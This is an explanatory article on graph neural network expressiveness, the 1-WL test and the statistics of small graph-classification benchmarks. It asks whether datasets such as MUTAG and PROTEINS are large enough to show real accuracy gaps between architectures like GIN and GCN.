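# Can small graph-classification benchmarks separate neural network architectures?

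## What is a graph-classification benchmark, and what does it mean for a network to be more expressive?

Graph classification is the task of predicting one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic. A graph-classification benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled graphs. Researchers train models on some of the graphs and compare their accuracy on the rest. The usual models today are graph neural networks (GNNs), which take a graph as input. GNN architectures differ in which graphs they can tell apart, and theorists have proved the limits of many of them. Yet architectures that provably differ in this ability often score about the same on the small datasets long used to compare them. This could mean that the extra ability is useless, or that the datasets cannot show it.

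### Graphs, molecules and datasets

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. Nodes can have features, which are numbers or categories attached to them. For example, nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached. Without the hydrogens, which some datasets omit, it becomes a graph with nine nodes and nine edges: six bonds around the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. Each node's feature is the type of atom it represents.

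The dataset MUTAG contains 188 nitro compounds with seven atom types. *Topological Neural Networks* (2024) describes the label as whether a compound is mutagenic in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. A model takes a compound's atoms and bonds as input and predicts one of two classes. The atoms are numbered arbitrarily, so renumbering them must not change the output. Two graphs that match exactly after some renumbering are isomorphic, and for this purpose they are the same graph.

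MUTAG is one of the TU datasets, a collection of mostly small graph datasets that Kersting, Kriege and colleagues gathered at TU Dortmund as *Benchmark Data Sets for Graph Kernels* (2016). Eight of these datasets appear often in the literature. The sizes below come from the Dortmund page, and the counts of node types come from *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022).

| Dataset | One graph is | Label to predict | Graphs | Classes | Mean nodes | Mean edges | Node types |
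|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | a nitro compound | mutagenic or not | 188 | 2 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 7 |
| ENZYMES | a protein, by structural element | top-level enzyme class | 600 | 6 | 32.6 | 62.1 | 3 |
| IMDB-BINARY | an actor's circle of co-stars | film genre | 1,000 | 2 | 19.8 | 96.5 | none |
| PROTEINS | a protein, by structural element | enzyme or not | 1,113 | 2 | 39.1 | 72.8 | 3 |
| DD | a protein, by amino acid | enzyme or not | 1,178 | 2 | 284.3 | 715.7 | 89 |
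| REDDIT-BINARY | an online discussion thread | type of forum | 2,000 | 2 | 429.6 | 497.8 | none |
| NCI1 | a chemical compound | active in an anticancer screen or not | 4,110 | 2 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 37 |
| COLLAB | a researcher's circle of co-authors | field of physics | 5,000 | 3 | 74.5 | 2,457.8 | none |

The same protein data can be turned into graphs in different ways. In ENZYMES and PROTEINS, each node is a helix, sheet or turn, and an edge joins elements that are neighbours along the amino-acid chain or close in space (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020, *TUDataset*). DD draws on the same protein data as PROTEINS but has a node for every amino acid, so its graphs are about seven times larger. The three social datasets (IMDB-BINARY, REDDIT-BINARY and COLLAB) come without node features, so researchers have to supply some to train a network. In *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*,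 Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave every REDDIT node the same constant feature and described each IMDB or COLLAB node by its degree, the number of its neighbours.

Many of these datasets entered machine learning through research on graph kernels. A graph kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two graphs. A standard classifier, such as a support vector machine, then uses a table of these similarities for all pairs of graphs. Kernels were the main approach to graph classification for years, especially where graphs were few, according to Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021) in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*. The table grows with the square of the number of graphs, so the method suited datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand graphs. Researchers later tested neural networks on the same datasets. By 2020 the Dortmund collection had grown to more than 120 datasets,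 some with tens of thousands of graphs, but its curators complained that most papers still tested on the same few small ones. The collection is still used. *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) evaluates a new method on it and cites its ready-made data loaders and baselines as one reason.

### Message passing and readout

Most GNNs are message-passing networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. The state of node $v$ is a vector $h_v$, which starts out as the node's features. Each round, or layer, then has two steps:

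$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(t-1)}, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection that ignores order but keeps repeats, so two carbon neighbours count as two. In one simple version, AGGREGATE adds up the neighbours' vectors, and UPDATE multiplies the node's own vector by one weight matrix and the sum by another, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices, which all nodes in a layer share.

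In nitrobenzene, after one round, the nitrogen's state depends on one carbon and two oxygens. The state of the carbon next to it depends on two carbons and a nitrogen, which distinguishes it from the other five carbons. After two rounds, the nitro group affects the states of atoms two bonds away from the nitrogen, and after $T$ rounds, each atom's state depends on everything within $T$ bonds of it.

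The last step, the readout, combines the final states of all nodes into one vector for the graph, $h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}(\{\!\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in V\}\!\})$. The readout is often a plain sum or average. A small classifier then turns that vector into a predicted label.

How a network combines the states of a node's neighbours affects what it can tell apart. Suppose one node has two neighbours and another has three, and all five neighbours are in the same state $a$. The average and the maximum are both $a$ for each node, but the sums are $2a$ and $3a$. Xu and colleagues rank the sum above the average and the average above the maximum, because a sum can preserve the whole multiset of neighbour states, an average preserves only their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which states occur.

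### The 1-WL test

The standard yardstick for message-passing networks is much older than they are. The first-order Weisfeiler-Leman procedure, or 1-WL test, goes back to work by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman in 1968 and is a quick, incomplete check of whether two graphs are isomorphic. It gives every node a colour, then recolours all nodes in rounds. Nodes start with one common colour, or with colours that stand for their features if they have any. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, write the update as

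$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big),$$

where HASH assigns a new colour to each distinct pair of old colour and neighbours' colours, and never the same colour to two different pairs. After each round one counts how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the counts differ, the graphs are certainly not isomorphic. If a round no longer increases the number of colours and the counts still agree, the procedure stops without an answer.

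1-WL can distinguish a path of four nodes from a star of four nodes (one centre, three tips). Every node starts white. After one round, each node's colour encodes its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three, so 1-WL separates the graphs by their different colour counts.

A ring and a pair of separate triangles can each have six nodes and six edges. In the ring, edges join 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. In the triangles, edges join 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1, and 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. The two graphs are different because the ring is connected, while no path leads from one triangle to the other.

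All twelve nodes start white. In round one, node 1 of the ring has the pair (white, {{white, white}}), because it is white and has two white neighbours. The other eleven nodes, in the ring and the triangles, have the same pair. HASH turns this pair into one new colour, say grey, so each graph now has six grey nodes. The round did not increase the number of colours, so the procedure stops. Running it longer would only replace grey with another single colour.

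A message-passing network can't distinguish the two graphs either if all twelve nodes start with the same vector $x$. Each node aggregates two copies of $x$ and applies the same functions with the same weights, so all twelve nodes have identical vectors after every round. The readout combines six copies of that vector for the ring and six for the triangles, so the two outputs are identical whatever the weights. If the task is to say whether a graph contains a triangle, the network gets one of the two wrong however long it trains. Atom types help only if they make the outputs differ, which they don't if all the atoms are carbon.

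*A Novel Higher-order Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Convolution* (2020) uses a general form of this example that isn't limited to six nodes. A set of disjoint triangles and a set of disjoint longer cycles get the same output if they have the same total number of nodes. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) explains that this happens because 1-WL gives all nodes the same colour in a regular graph, where every node has the same number of neighbours.

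### The theorem and the ways past it

Xu and colleagues, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, proved that if any message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, 1-WL separates them too, provided that the network and 1-WL start from the same node information. The proof is by induction over rounds. Nodes with the same starting colour have the same starting vector. Suppose that after some round, nodes with the same colour always have the same state. If two nodes share a colour after the next round, they must have had the same colour and the same multiset of neighbours' colours before it, since HASH never merges different pairs. They therefore had the same state and the same multiset of neighbours' states, so the network computes the same new state for both. Two graphs with equal colour counts therefore have equal collections of states, and the readout gives them the same output.

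Conversely, a network separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates if it has enough layers and its aggregation, update and readout are all injective (different inputs always give different outputs). Xu and colleagues designed the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) to meet this condition. It sums the neighbours' states, adds the node's own state weighted by $1+\epsilon$, and passes the result through a small multi-layer network. Two popular earlier designs, GCN and GraphSAGE, fail to separate some pairs that 1-WL separates in the forms that Xu and colleagues analyse, which aggregate by average and by maximum respectively. *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states the combined result, that 1-WL separates two graphs if and only if some message-passing network does.

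An architecture's expressiveness is the set of pairs of graphs it can map to different outputs with some choice of weights. One architecture is more expressive than another if it can separate every pair the other can and at least one more. GIN is more expressive than a network that averages, and no plain message-passing network is more expressive than GIN.

The bound is less restrictive than the ring and triangles might suggest. Jegelka notes that 1-WL separates any two non-isomorphic trees, and that its chance of failing on randomly drawn graphs goes to zero as the graphs grow. Message-passing networks mostly miss information about cycles and distances. In general, they cannot determine the length of a graph's shortest cycle, its number of cycles or its diameter. Rings matter in chemistry, which is one reason researchers looked for more expressive designs.

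- Higher-order networks keep a state for each group of $k$ nodes instead of each single node. With groups of three, a triangle gets a starting colour of its own, which no group in the six-node ring has. The price is size: an average DD graph, with 284 nodes, has about 23 million ordered triples.
- Subgraph methods run message passing on many altered copies of a graph, for example with one node deleted. Deleting a node from the ring leaves a path of five nodes. Deleting one from the triangles leaves a triangle and a lone edge, and 1-WL tells these remainders apart in its second round.
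- Added structural features put the missing information into the nodes before message passing begins. The number of triangles a node belongs to is zero everywhere in the ring and one everywhere in the triangles, so here a single extra number is enough.

With random or unique node identifiers, a network can in principle approximate any function on graphs of a fixed size, but random identifiers also make its output random.

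### Expressiveness, trainability and generalisation

An expressiveness theorem proves that suitable weights exist. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training graphs, and Morris, Lipman and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this process will reach suitable weights. Whether it does is a separate question, called trainability.

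Generalisation is separate again: it is how well a trained model does on graphs it was not trained on. Training minimises the average loss over $N$ known graphs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, F(G_i)\big),$$

where $F(G_i)$ is the model's prediction, $y_i$ the true label and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. What matters in use is the expected loss over all graphs of the same kind, which nobody can compute. A model that gave each training graph a private code and memorised its label would bring the sum to zero and have learned nothing about the next molecule. Zopf accordingly treats sufficient expressiveness as necessary for good generalisation and far from sufficient for it.

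*Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) calls generalisation and optimisation "severely understudied" in GNNs and criticises existing results on expressiveness as coarse. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) shows that knowing which graphs an architecture can separate gives limited insight into how well it will generalise. The importance of expressiveness also depends on the task. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the 1-WL bound is the main constraint for molecular properties that depend on counting rings, while many node-labelling tasks are limited first by other factors, such as too little data. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a more expressive network will score higher, but no theorem guarantees it.

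### Training, validation and test data

To estimate how well a network generalises, researchers split a dataset into three parts. They fit the weights on the training part. They use the validation part to choose settings that gradient descent does not fit, such as the number of layers or the epoch (one pass through the training graphs) at which to stop. They measure final accuracy on the test part, which gives an unbiased estimate only if they have not used it to make any choice.

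A single split of a small dataset wastes data and makes the result depend on luck. Researchers therefore usually use 10-fold cross-validation. They divide the graphs into ten roughly equal parts, or folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has served once as the test set. They then report the average of the ten accuracies. On MUTAG, each test fold has 18 or 19 graphs. *TUDataset* also sets aside a random tenth of each training portion for validation, which on MUTAG leaves about 152 graphs for fitting weights and 17 for choosing settings. It runs the full cross-validation ten times with new splits, for a hundred runs in all.

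A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training graphs that do not recur elsewhere. Its training accuracy keeps rising while its accuracy on new graphs stalls or falls. For example, the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel represents each graph by its 1-WL colour counts. Each added round refines the colours, so the kernel separates at least as many graphs as before. But finer colours are also rarer, and a colour that occurs in one training graph and nowhere else does not help classify a test graph. The Dortmund collection's curators warn that too many rounds lead this kernel to overfit, so separating more graphs can lower accuracy on new ones.

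### Saturation

A benchmark has separating power if it gives reliably different scores to models that differ in the property of interest, here expressiveness. It is saturated when its leading models have reached a plateau and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in language-model benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap, which is how much the gap would vary by chance because the test set is finite. A gap of less than about two standard errors counts as a tie.

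Their formal definition also requires the top scores to be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are tied but not close to the ceiling, that is stagnation. They concede that the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because the true ceiling is seldom known, so their own measure uses the highest score anyone has reached instead.

A plateau can therefore lie far below 100%. If the five best networks on a two-class dataset all score between 74% and 76%, and chance alone could move each score by several points, the dataset is saturated even though each network misclassifies about a quarter of the graphs. Akhtar and colleagues warn against taking such a cluster as evidence that the task is solved. The models may share a weakness, and the benchmark can start to separate models again if a later design overcomes it. The graphs may also contain too little information to predict the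 label any better. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

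## What did the first tests of more and less expressive networks find?

Xu and colleagues proved that some aggregators are more expressive than others, then trained GIN and several weaker variants on nine small datasets to see whether the ranking held in practice. The more expressive networks generally fitted the training graphs better, but most of the variants scored about the same on new graphs.

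### What sums, averages and maxima keep

GIN computes the state of node $v$ in layer $t$ as

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\, h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network with at least two layers. The number $\epsilon$ keeps a node's own state distinct from its neighbours' states. If it is zero, a carbon whose only neighbour is a nitrogen has the same total as a nitrogen whose only neighbour is a carbon.

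The proof that a sum can preserve everything about the neighbours works like decimal notation. Suppose carbon has the code 0.1, nitrogen 0.01 and oxygen 0.001. An atom with two carbons and one oxygen as neighbours then has the sum 0.201, and each digit counts one type of atom. As long as no atom has ten or more neighbours, different neighbourhoods always have different sums. In practice, networks use a vector with one entry per type, which makes it easy to compare the three aggregators. Here carbon is (1, 0) and oxygen is (0, 1):

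| Neighbours | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| one carbon, one oxygen | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| one carbon, two oxygens | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| two carbons, two oxygens | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

The sum is different for each of the three neighbourhoods. The average is the same for the first and third, and the maximum is the same for all three. But Xu and colleagues note that the average is as powerful as the sum when nodes have varied features that seldom repeat.

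A second weakness of GCN and GraphSAGE is that they transform states with a single layer, which multiplies them by weights and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose one node has five neighbours in state 1 and another has two neighbours in states 2 and 3. With a positive weight $w$, the transformed states add up to $5w$ for both nodes. With a negative weight, both totals are zero, so no choice of weight separates the nodes. Adding a constant can help. With a weight of 1, subtracting 1 before replacing negatives with zero gives totals of 0 and 3. But even with constants, a single layer, unlike an MLP, cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

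### The design of the experiment

Six of the nine datasets were MUTAG, PROTEINS, NCI1, IMDB-BINARY, REDDIT-BINARY and COLLAB. The other three were PTC (344 compounds, labelled by whether they cause cancer in rats), IMDB-MULTI (1,500 graphs, three classes) and REDDIT-MULTI5K (5,000 graphs, five classes).

Xu and colleagues combined each of the three aggregators with either a two-layer MLP or a single-layer perceptron, giving six variants. The sum with an MLP is GIN. With a single-layer perceptron, the average is nearly the same as GCN and the maximum is nearly the same as GraphSAGE. The variants were otherwise identical, with five layers, counting the input, and a readout that used the node states from every layer. The readout was a sum on the molecule and protein datasets and an average on the social ones, where averaging gave better test scores.

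The team used identical settings for every variant when measuring training accuracy, including 64 numbers per node state. To measure test accuracy, they ran 10-fold cross-validation and tuned the width, batch size, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and number of training epochs. The published figures are scores from the best epoch, and such scores tend to be too high.

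### Training accuracy followed the theory, and test accuracy mostly did not

GIN fitted almost all the training sets nearly perfectly. Variants with an MLP tended to fit better than those with a single layer, and sums tended to fit better than averages and maxima. Many of the weaker variants underfitted badly, meaning that they misclassified many of the graphs they had trained on. No network fitted the training graphs better than the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, as one would expect if 1-WL is the upper limit. (No model fitted IMDB-BINARY fully, because it contains identical graphs with different labels.)

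The test scores looked different. The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across the ten folds. The team did not run the maximum on the three largest datasets because it needed too much memory.

| Dataset | Sum, MLP (GIN) | Sum, single layer | Average, MLP | Average, single layer (GCN-like) | Maximum, MLP | Maximum, single layer (GraphSAGE-like) | Subtree kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
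| MUTAG | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 90.0 ± 8.8 | 83.5 ± 6.3 | 85.6 ± 5.8 | 84.0 ± 6.1 | 85.1 ± 7.6 | 90.4 ± 5.7 |
| PTC | 64.6 ± 7.0 | 63.1 ± 5.7 | 66.6 ± 6.9 | 64.2 ± 4.3 | 64.6 ± 10.2 | 63.9 ± 7.7 | 59.9 ± 4.3 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 76.2 ± 2.6 | 75.5 ± 3.4 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 75.9 ± 3.2 | 75.0 ± 3.1 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 ± 1.7 | 82.0 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 1.8 | 80.2 ± 2.0 | 77.8 ± 1.3 | 77.7 ± 1.5 | 86.0 ± 1.8 |
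| IMDB-BINARY | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 74.1 ± 5.0 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 74.0 ± 3.4 | 73.2 ± 5.8 | 72.3 ± 5.3 | 73.8 ± 3.9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 52.3 ± 2.8 | 52.2 ± 2.4 | 52.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 3.8 | 51.1 ± 3.6 | 50.9 ± 2.2 | 50.9 ± 3.8 |
| COLLAB | 80.2 ± 1.9 | 80.6 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 2.3 | 79.0 ± 1.8 | – | – | 78.9 ± 1.9 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 92.4 ± 2.5 | 90.0 ± 2.7 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | – | – | 81.0 ± 3.1 |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | 57.5 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 1.6 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | – | – | 52.5 ± 2.1 |

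On PROTEINS, all six variants scored within 0.7 points of each other, with GIN at 76.2, the GCN-like variant at 76.0 and the GraphSAGE-like variant at 75.9. On MUTAG, a less expressive network, the sum with a single layer, scored highest, and on PTC the average with an MLP did. However, a significance test found no significant difference between GIN and the best network on any dataset. Outside REDDIT, the order matched the theory most clearly on NCI1, where sums did best, then averages, then maxima, with five points between top and bottom.

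Two other comparisons count against a simple link between expressiveness and test accuracy. The GIN in the table fixes $\epsilon$ at zero. A version with a learned $\epsilon$ can separate slightly more graphs, but it scored the same on NCI1 and up to 0.9 points lower on the other eight datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the fixed version generalises better because it is simpler. The subtree kernel, which can tell many graphs apart but can't learn which combinations of features matter, fitted the training graphs at least as well as any network. It beat all the networks on NCI1 but trailed GIN by 11 points on REDDIT-BINARY.

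Xu and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect expressive networks to generalise well. A later experiment in *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) compared increasingly expressive models. The moderately expressive ones had the lowest test error, and the most expressive ones overfitted.

### The exception: REDDIT-BINARY

The 42-point gap between GIN and the averaging variants on REDDIT-BINARY is far too large to be chance, and it follows directly from the theory. All nodes in this dataset started with the same feature, so averaging left every node in every graph in the same state after each layer. The readout was also an average, so it produced the same vector for a thread with 50 users as for one with 500, and the network had to give every graph the same label. Because the two classes are equally common, it was right exactly half the time in every fold, so the standard deviation is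 zero. With five equally common classes, the same failure gives 20.0% accuracy.

A sum avoids this problem because it depends on how many neighbours a node has. When Xu and colleagues supplied that number as a node feature, the accuracy of the average with an MLP rose to 71.2 ± 4.6% on REDDIT-BINARY and 41.3 ± 2.1% on REDDIT-MULTI5K. In principle, a network given each node's degree can recover the sum from the average. A limit on what the network can compute therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining 21-point gap on REDDIT-BINARY, which may instead reflect what the network learns easily in training.

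The score of 50.0 also depends on the averaging readout. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) tested a structure-blind baseline, which uses the nodes' features but not the edges. It adds up the features of all nodes, so when they are identical it can learn only from the number of nodes. It still reached 72.1 ± 7.8 on REDDIT-BINARY. An averaging network with a summing readout could also have used the number of nodes, and would probably have scored well above 50.

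So 2,000 graphs are enough to separate two architectures when predicting the label requires something one of them cannot compute and the input contains no other information about the label. The molecule and protein datasets are less demanding because their nodes have types, which even the weakest aggregator can use.

### Other early tests, and the first complaints about size

Morris and colleagues, who proved the 1-WL bound independently, compared a plain message-passing network with a higher-order one that also keeps states for pairs and triples of nodes. The higher-order network was more accurate on all seven small datasets they used, but by only two to four points (75.5 against 72.2 on PROTEINS and 86.1 against 82.2 on MUTAG, for example). They also left the message-passing weights at their random initial values and trained only the final classifier. This barely changed the plain network's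 accuracy on MUTAG (82.7 untrained, 82.2 trained) but lowered it from 74.3 to 58.6 on NCI1. If training the message-passing weights doesn't improve accuracy on a dataset, that dataset is unlikely to be much use for detecting subtler differences between networks.

The same paper reports much larger gains on QM9, a collection of 133,385 small molecules with twelve numerical properties to predict. The best higher-order variant cut the average error by more than 94% on four properties, by 4% on another, and not at all on one. Adding layers to the plain network to match the variant's parameter count did not improve its results. Size may not be the only reason for the contrast with the small datasets, because QM9's targets come from quantum-chemical calculations based on each molecule's structure and so lack the measurement noise that affects laboratory labels.

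Two papers from 2019 attributed ties to small datasets. In *edGNN*, Jaume, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) extended the 1-WL result to graphs with directed, labeled edges and built a network that matches the 1-WL test's power. They compared it with two graph kernels and another GNN on MUTAG and four versions of PTC. Averaged over ten runs, edGNN's score was the highest only on MUTAG, at 86.9 against 85.4 for both kernels. The team conjectured that datasets this small do not allow the most expressive models to show their potential.

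They also argued that a more powerful model should score higher in the best case, and cited edGNN's best run out of ten, which reached 88.8 on MUTAG. This is weak evidence, because it compares one model's best run with the ordinary scores of the others. Even edGNN's best run scored below a kernel on three of the five datasets. The best runs are more useful as a measure of noise, since they beat edGNN's own average by 1.7 to 3.1 points, which is more than its average lead over the kernels on MUTAG.

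The second complaint came from a team that included two of GIN's designers, Weihua Hu and Jure Leskovec. In *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large collection of other graphs and then adapts to the target task. They began with MUTAG and PTC, using the GIN paper's protocol. On MUTAG, GIN scored 89.3 ± 7.4 without pre-training and 92.4 ± 7.1 with one form of it. They reported that all the accuracies, including those of earlier methods, were within a standard deviation of each other, and concluded that the two datasets were too small for a statistically meaningful comparison.

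Hu and colleagues switched to eight molecular datasets with between 1,427 and 93,087 compounds each. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Without pre-training, GIN averaged 67.0%, slightly behind GCN (68.9%) and GraphSAGE (68.3%). With pre-training, GIN led with 74.2%, against 72.2% for GCN and 70.3% for GraphSAGE. They say GIN trailed without pre-training because simpler networks have an advantage when training data are scarce.

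These findings point to two different problems with small datasets. Noise can hide a real difference between networks when there are too few test graphs. With too few training graphs, the more expressive network may not learn to use its extra power, so there is no difference to find. A larger test set would fix only the first problem.

### Is training accuracy a fair measure of expressiveness?

Xu and colleagues used training accuracy to compare expressiveness. If a network classifies all its training graphs correctly, it must be able to separate the ones with different labels. Low training accuracy does not prove that a network lacks this ability, because suitable weights might exist that training did not find.

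Zopf gives an example of two equally expressive networks that fit the data differently. After one round of 1-WL, the highest possible accuracy on IMDB-BINARY is 88.6%. An ordinary neural network that took the 1-WL colour counts as input reached this limit. A one-layer GIN, which in theory can separate the same graphs, reached 73.7%. On PROTEINS, the limit was 99.7% and GIN reached 92.6%.

The readout also affects the fit. In *Towards Expressive Graph Representation*, Mao, Yao and Luo (2020) trained a version of GIN whose readout used only the last layer's states. They expected those states to contain all the information from earlier layers, but this version could not fit the training graphs of MUTAG and PTC, which the original GIN can. Its test accuracy was still almost the same as the original's, at 89.4% for both on MUTAG and 63.5% against 64.6% on PTC.

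Width also affects both how well a network trains and what it can compute. In *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, Loukas (2019) proved that message-passing networks lose much of their power when depth and width are restricted, and that they cannot solve some graph problems unless the product of the two grows with the size of the graph. The GIN paper's training comparison gave all variants the same width, so it shows what each could fit at that width. A weaker variant might have caught up somewhat if it had been wider.

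But extra width does not guarantee a good fit. On NCI1, Errica and colleagues gave 10,000 hidden units to a baseline that ignores graph structure, and it still reached only about 67% training accuracy, while GIN reached about 100%. They took this as evidence that graph structure matters for fitting the data. It probably does, but Zopf calculated that a model given only the number of atoms of each type in a compound could classify up to 91.3% of NCI1 correctly. Most of the baseline's shortfall therefore comes from poor training rather than limited expressiveness.

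One possible reason for such failures is that the representations of two graphs can differ by a tiny amount. In the decimal code above, the 37th atom type in NCI1 would contribute $10^{-37}$ to the sum, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round away. The theorem only requires the sums to differ. Xu and colleagues left it to future work to study how close together the learned states lie. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) addresses this question with a network that has the same power as 1-WL but also keeps the distances between representations roughly in proportion to the differences between graphs. On two artificial tasks that require passing information across a graph, its accuracy stayed at 100% up to the longest distance tested, 15 steps, while standard message-passing networks increasingly failed as the distance grew.

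## How many graphs does it take to tell two architectures apart?

The graphs in a benchmark are a sample from a larger population, such as all nitro compounds, so a network's score depends partly on which graphs were sampled. The size of this effect determines how small a difference between two networks a dataset can reliably detect.

### The error of a single score

Suppose a trained network would classify a share $p$ of all graphs of some kind correctly. Its measured accuracy on $n$ independently drawn graphs will typically miss $p$ by about one standard error,

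$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a network with 89% accuracy on the 188 graphs of MUTAG, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 84.5% and 93.5%. The standard error is 1.3 points on PROTEINS (at 76% accuracy) and 0.6 on COLLAB (at 80%). Halving the standard error takes four times as many graphs.

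These figures are based on every graph in the dataset, because cross-validation tests each graph once. Accuracy on a single fold is much noisier. In a MUTAG fold of 19 graphs, each graph accounts for 5.3 points of accuracy, so a network can score 89.5% or 94.7% but nothing in between. The standard error within the fold is 7.2 points.

### Two networks on the same graphs

If two networks were tested on separate samples the size of MUTAG, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 3.2 points. In practice, both networks classify the same graphs and tend to misclassify the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Graphs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap.

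Say network A alone is right on $b$ graphs and network B alone is right on $c$. The gap is $(b-c)/n$. If the networks are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and $b-c$ typically differs from zero by about $\sqrt{b+c}$. Writing $d=(b+c)/n$ for the share of graphs on which they disagree gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, uses only the graphs that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. If networks A and B disagree on 10% of MUTAG, that is 19 graphs. If A is right on 12 of them and B on 7, A's accuracy is 2.7 points higher, but 19 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 36% of the time. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, A would have to be right on at least 15 of the 19, a gap of 5.9 points.

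This threshold is lower when the two architectures disagree on fewer graphs, but an exact paired test still needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to show a significant difference. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes this minimum in a study of language-model agents. Six graphs are 3.2% of MUTAG, so a smaller accuracy gap on that dataset cannot be significant.

A test can also miss a gap that really exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. At the 5% level with 80% power, a common target, the smallest detectable gap is

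$$\delta_{\min} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

A measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, 80% of measured gaps will exceed it. The table lists the gaps the formula gives for the eight datasets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Graphs | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
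| MUTAG | 188 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| DD | 1,178 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

At 10% disagreement, detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,800 graphs, more than any of these datasets has.

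These illustrative calculations assume that the graphs are independent, that the normal approximation holds, and that randomness in training adds no variation. The approximation slightly overstates the chance of detecting a gap on MUTAG, where an exact test with 19 disagreements would detect a 6.5-point gap about 76% of the time.

The disagreement rate is also an assumption, because accuracy tables don't show which graphs each network got wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found disagreement of only 2.5–7.5% when the same video model answered questions with and without extra evidence, but two separately trained networks may well disagree more. If both have accuracy $p$ and their successes have correlation $\rho$, they disagree on a share $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of the graphs. With a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about 10% of the graphs in MUTAG but 18%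 in PROTEINS, where the smallest detectable gap would then be 3.6 points instead of 2.7.

### A rule for published gaps

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) turns this calculation into a rule for language-model leaderboards. A benchmark with $N$ test items resolves a published gap if the ratio $q = N/N^*$ is at least 1, where $N^*$ is the number of items needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. This is equivalent to a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors.

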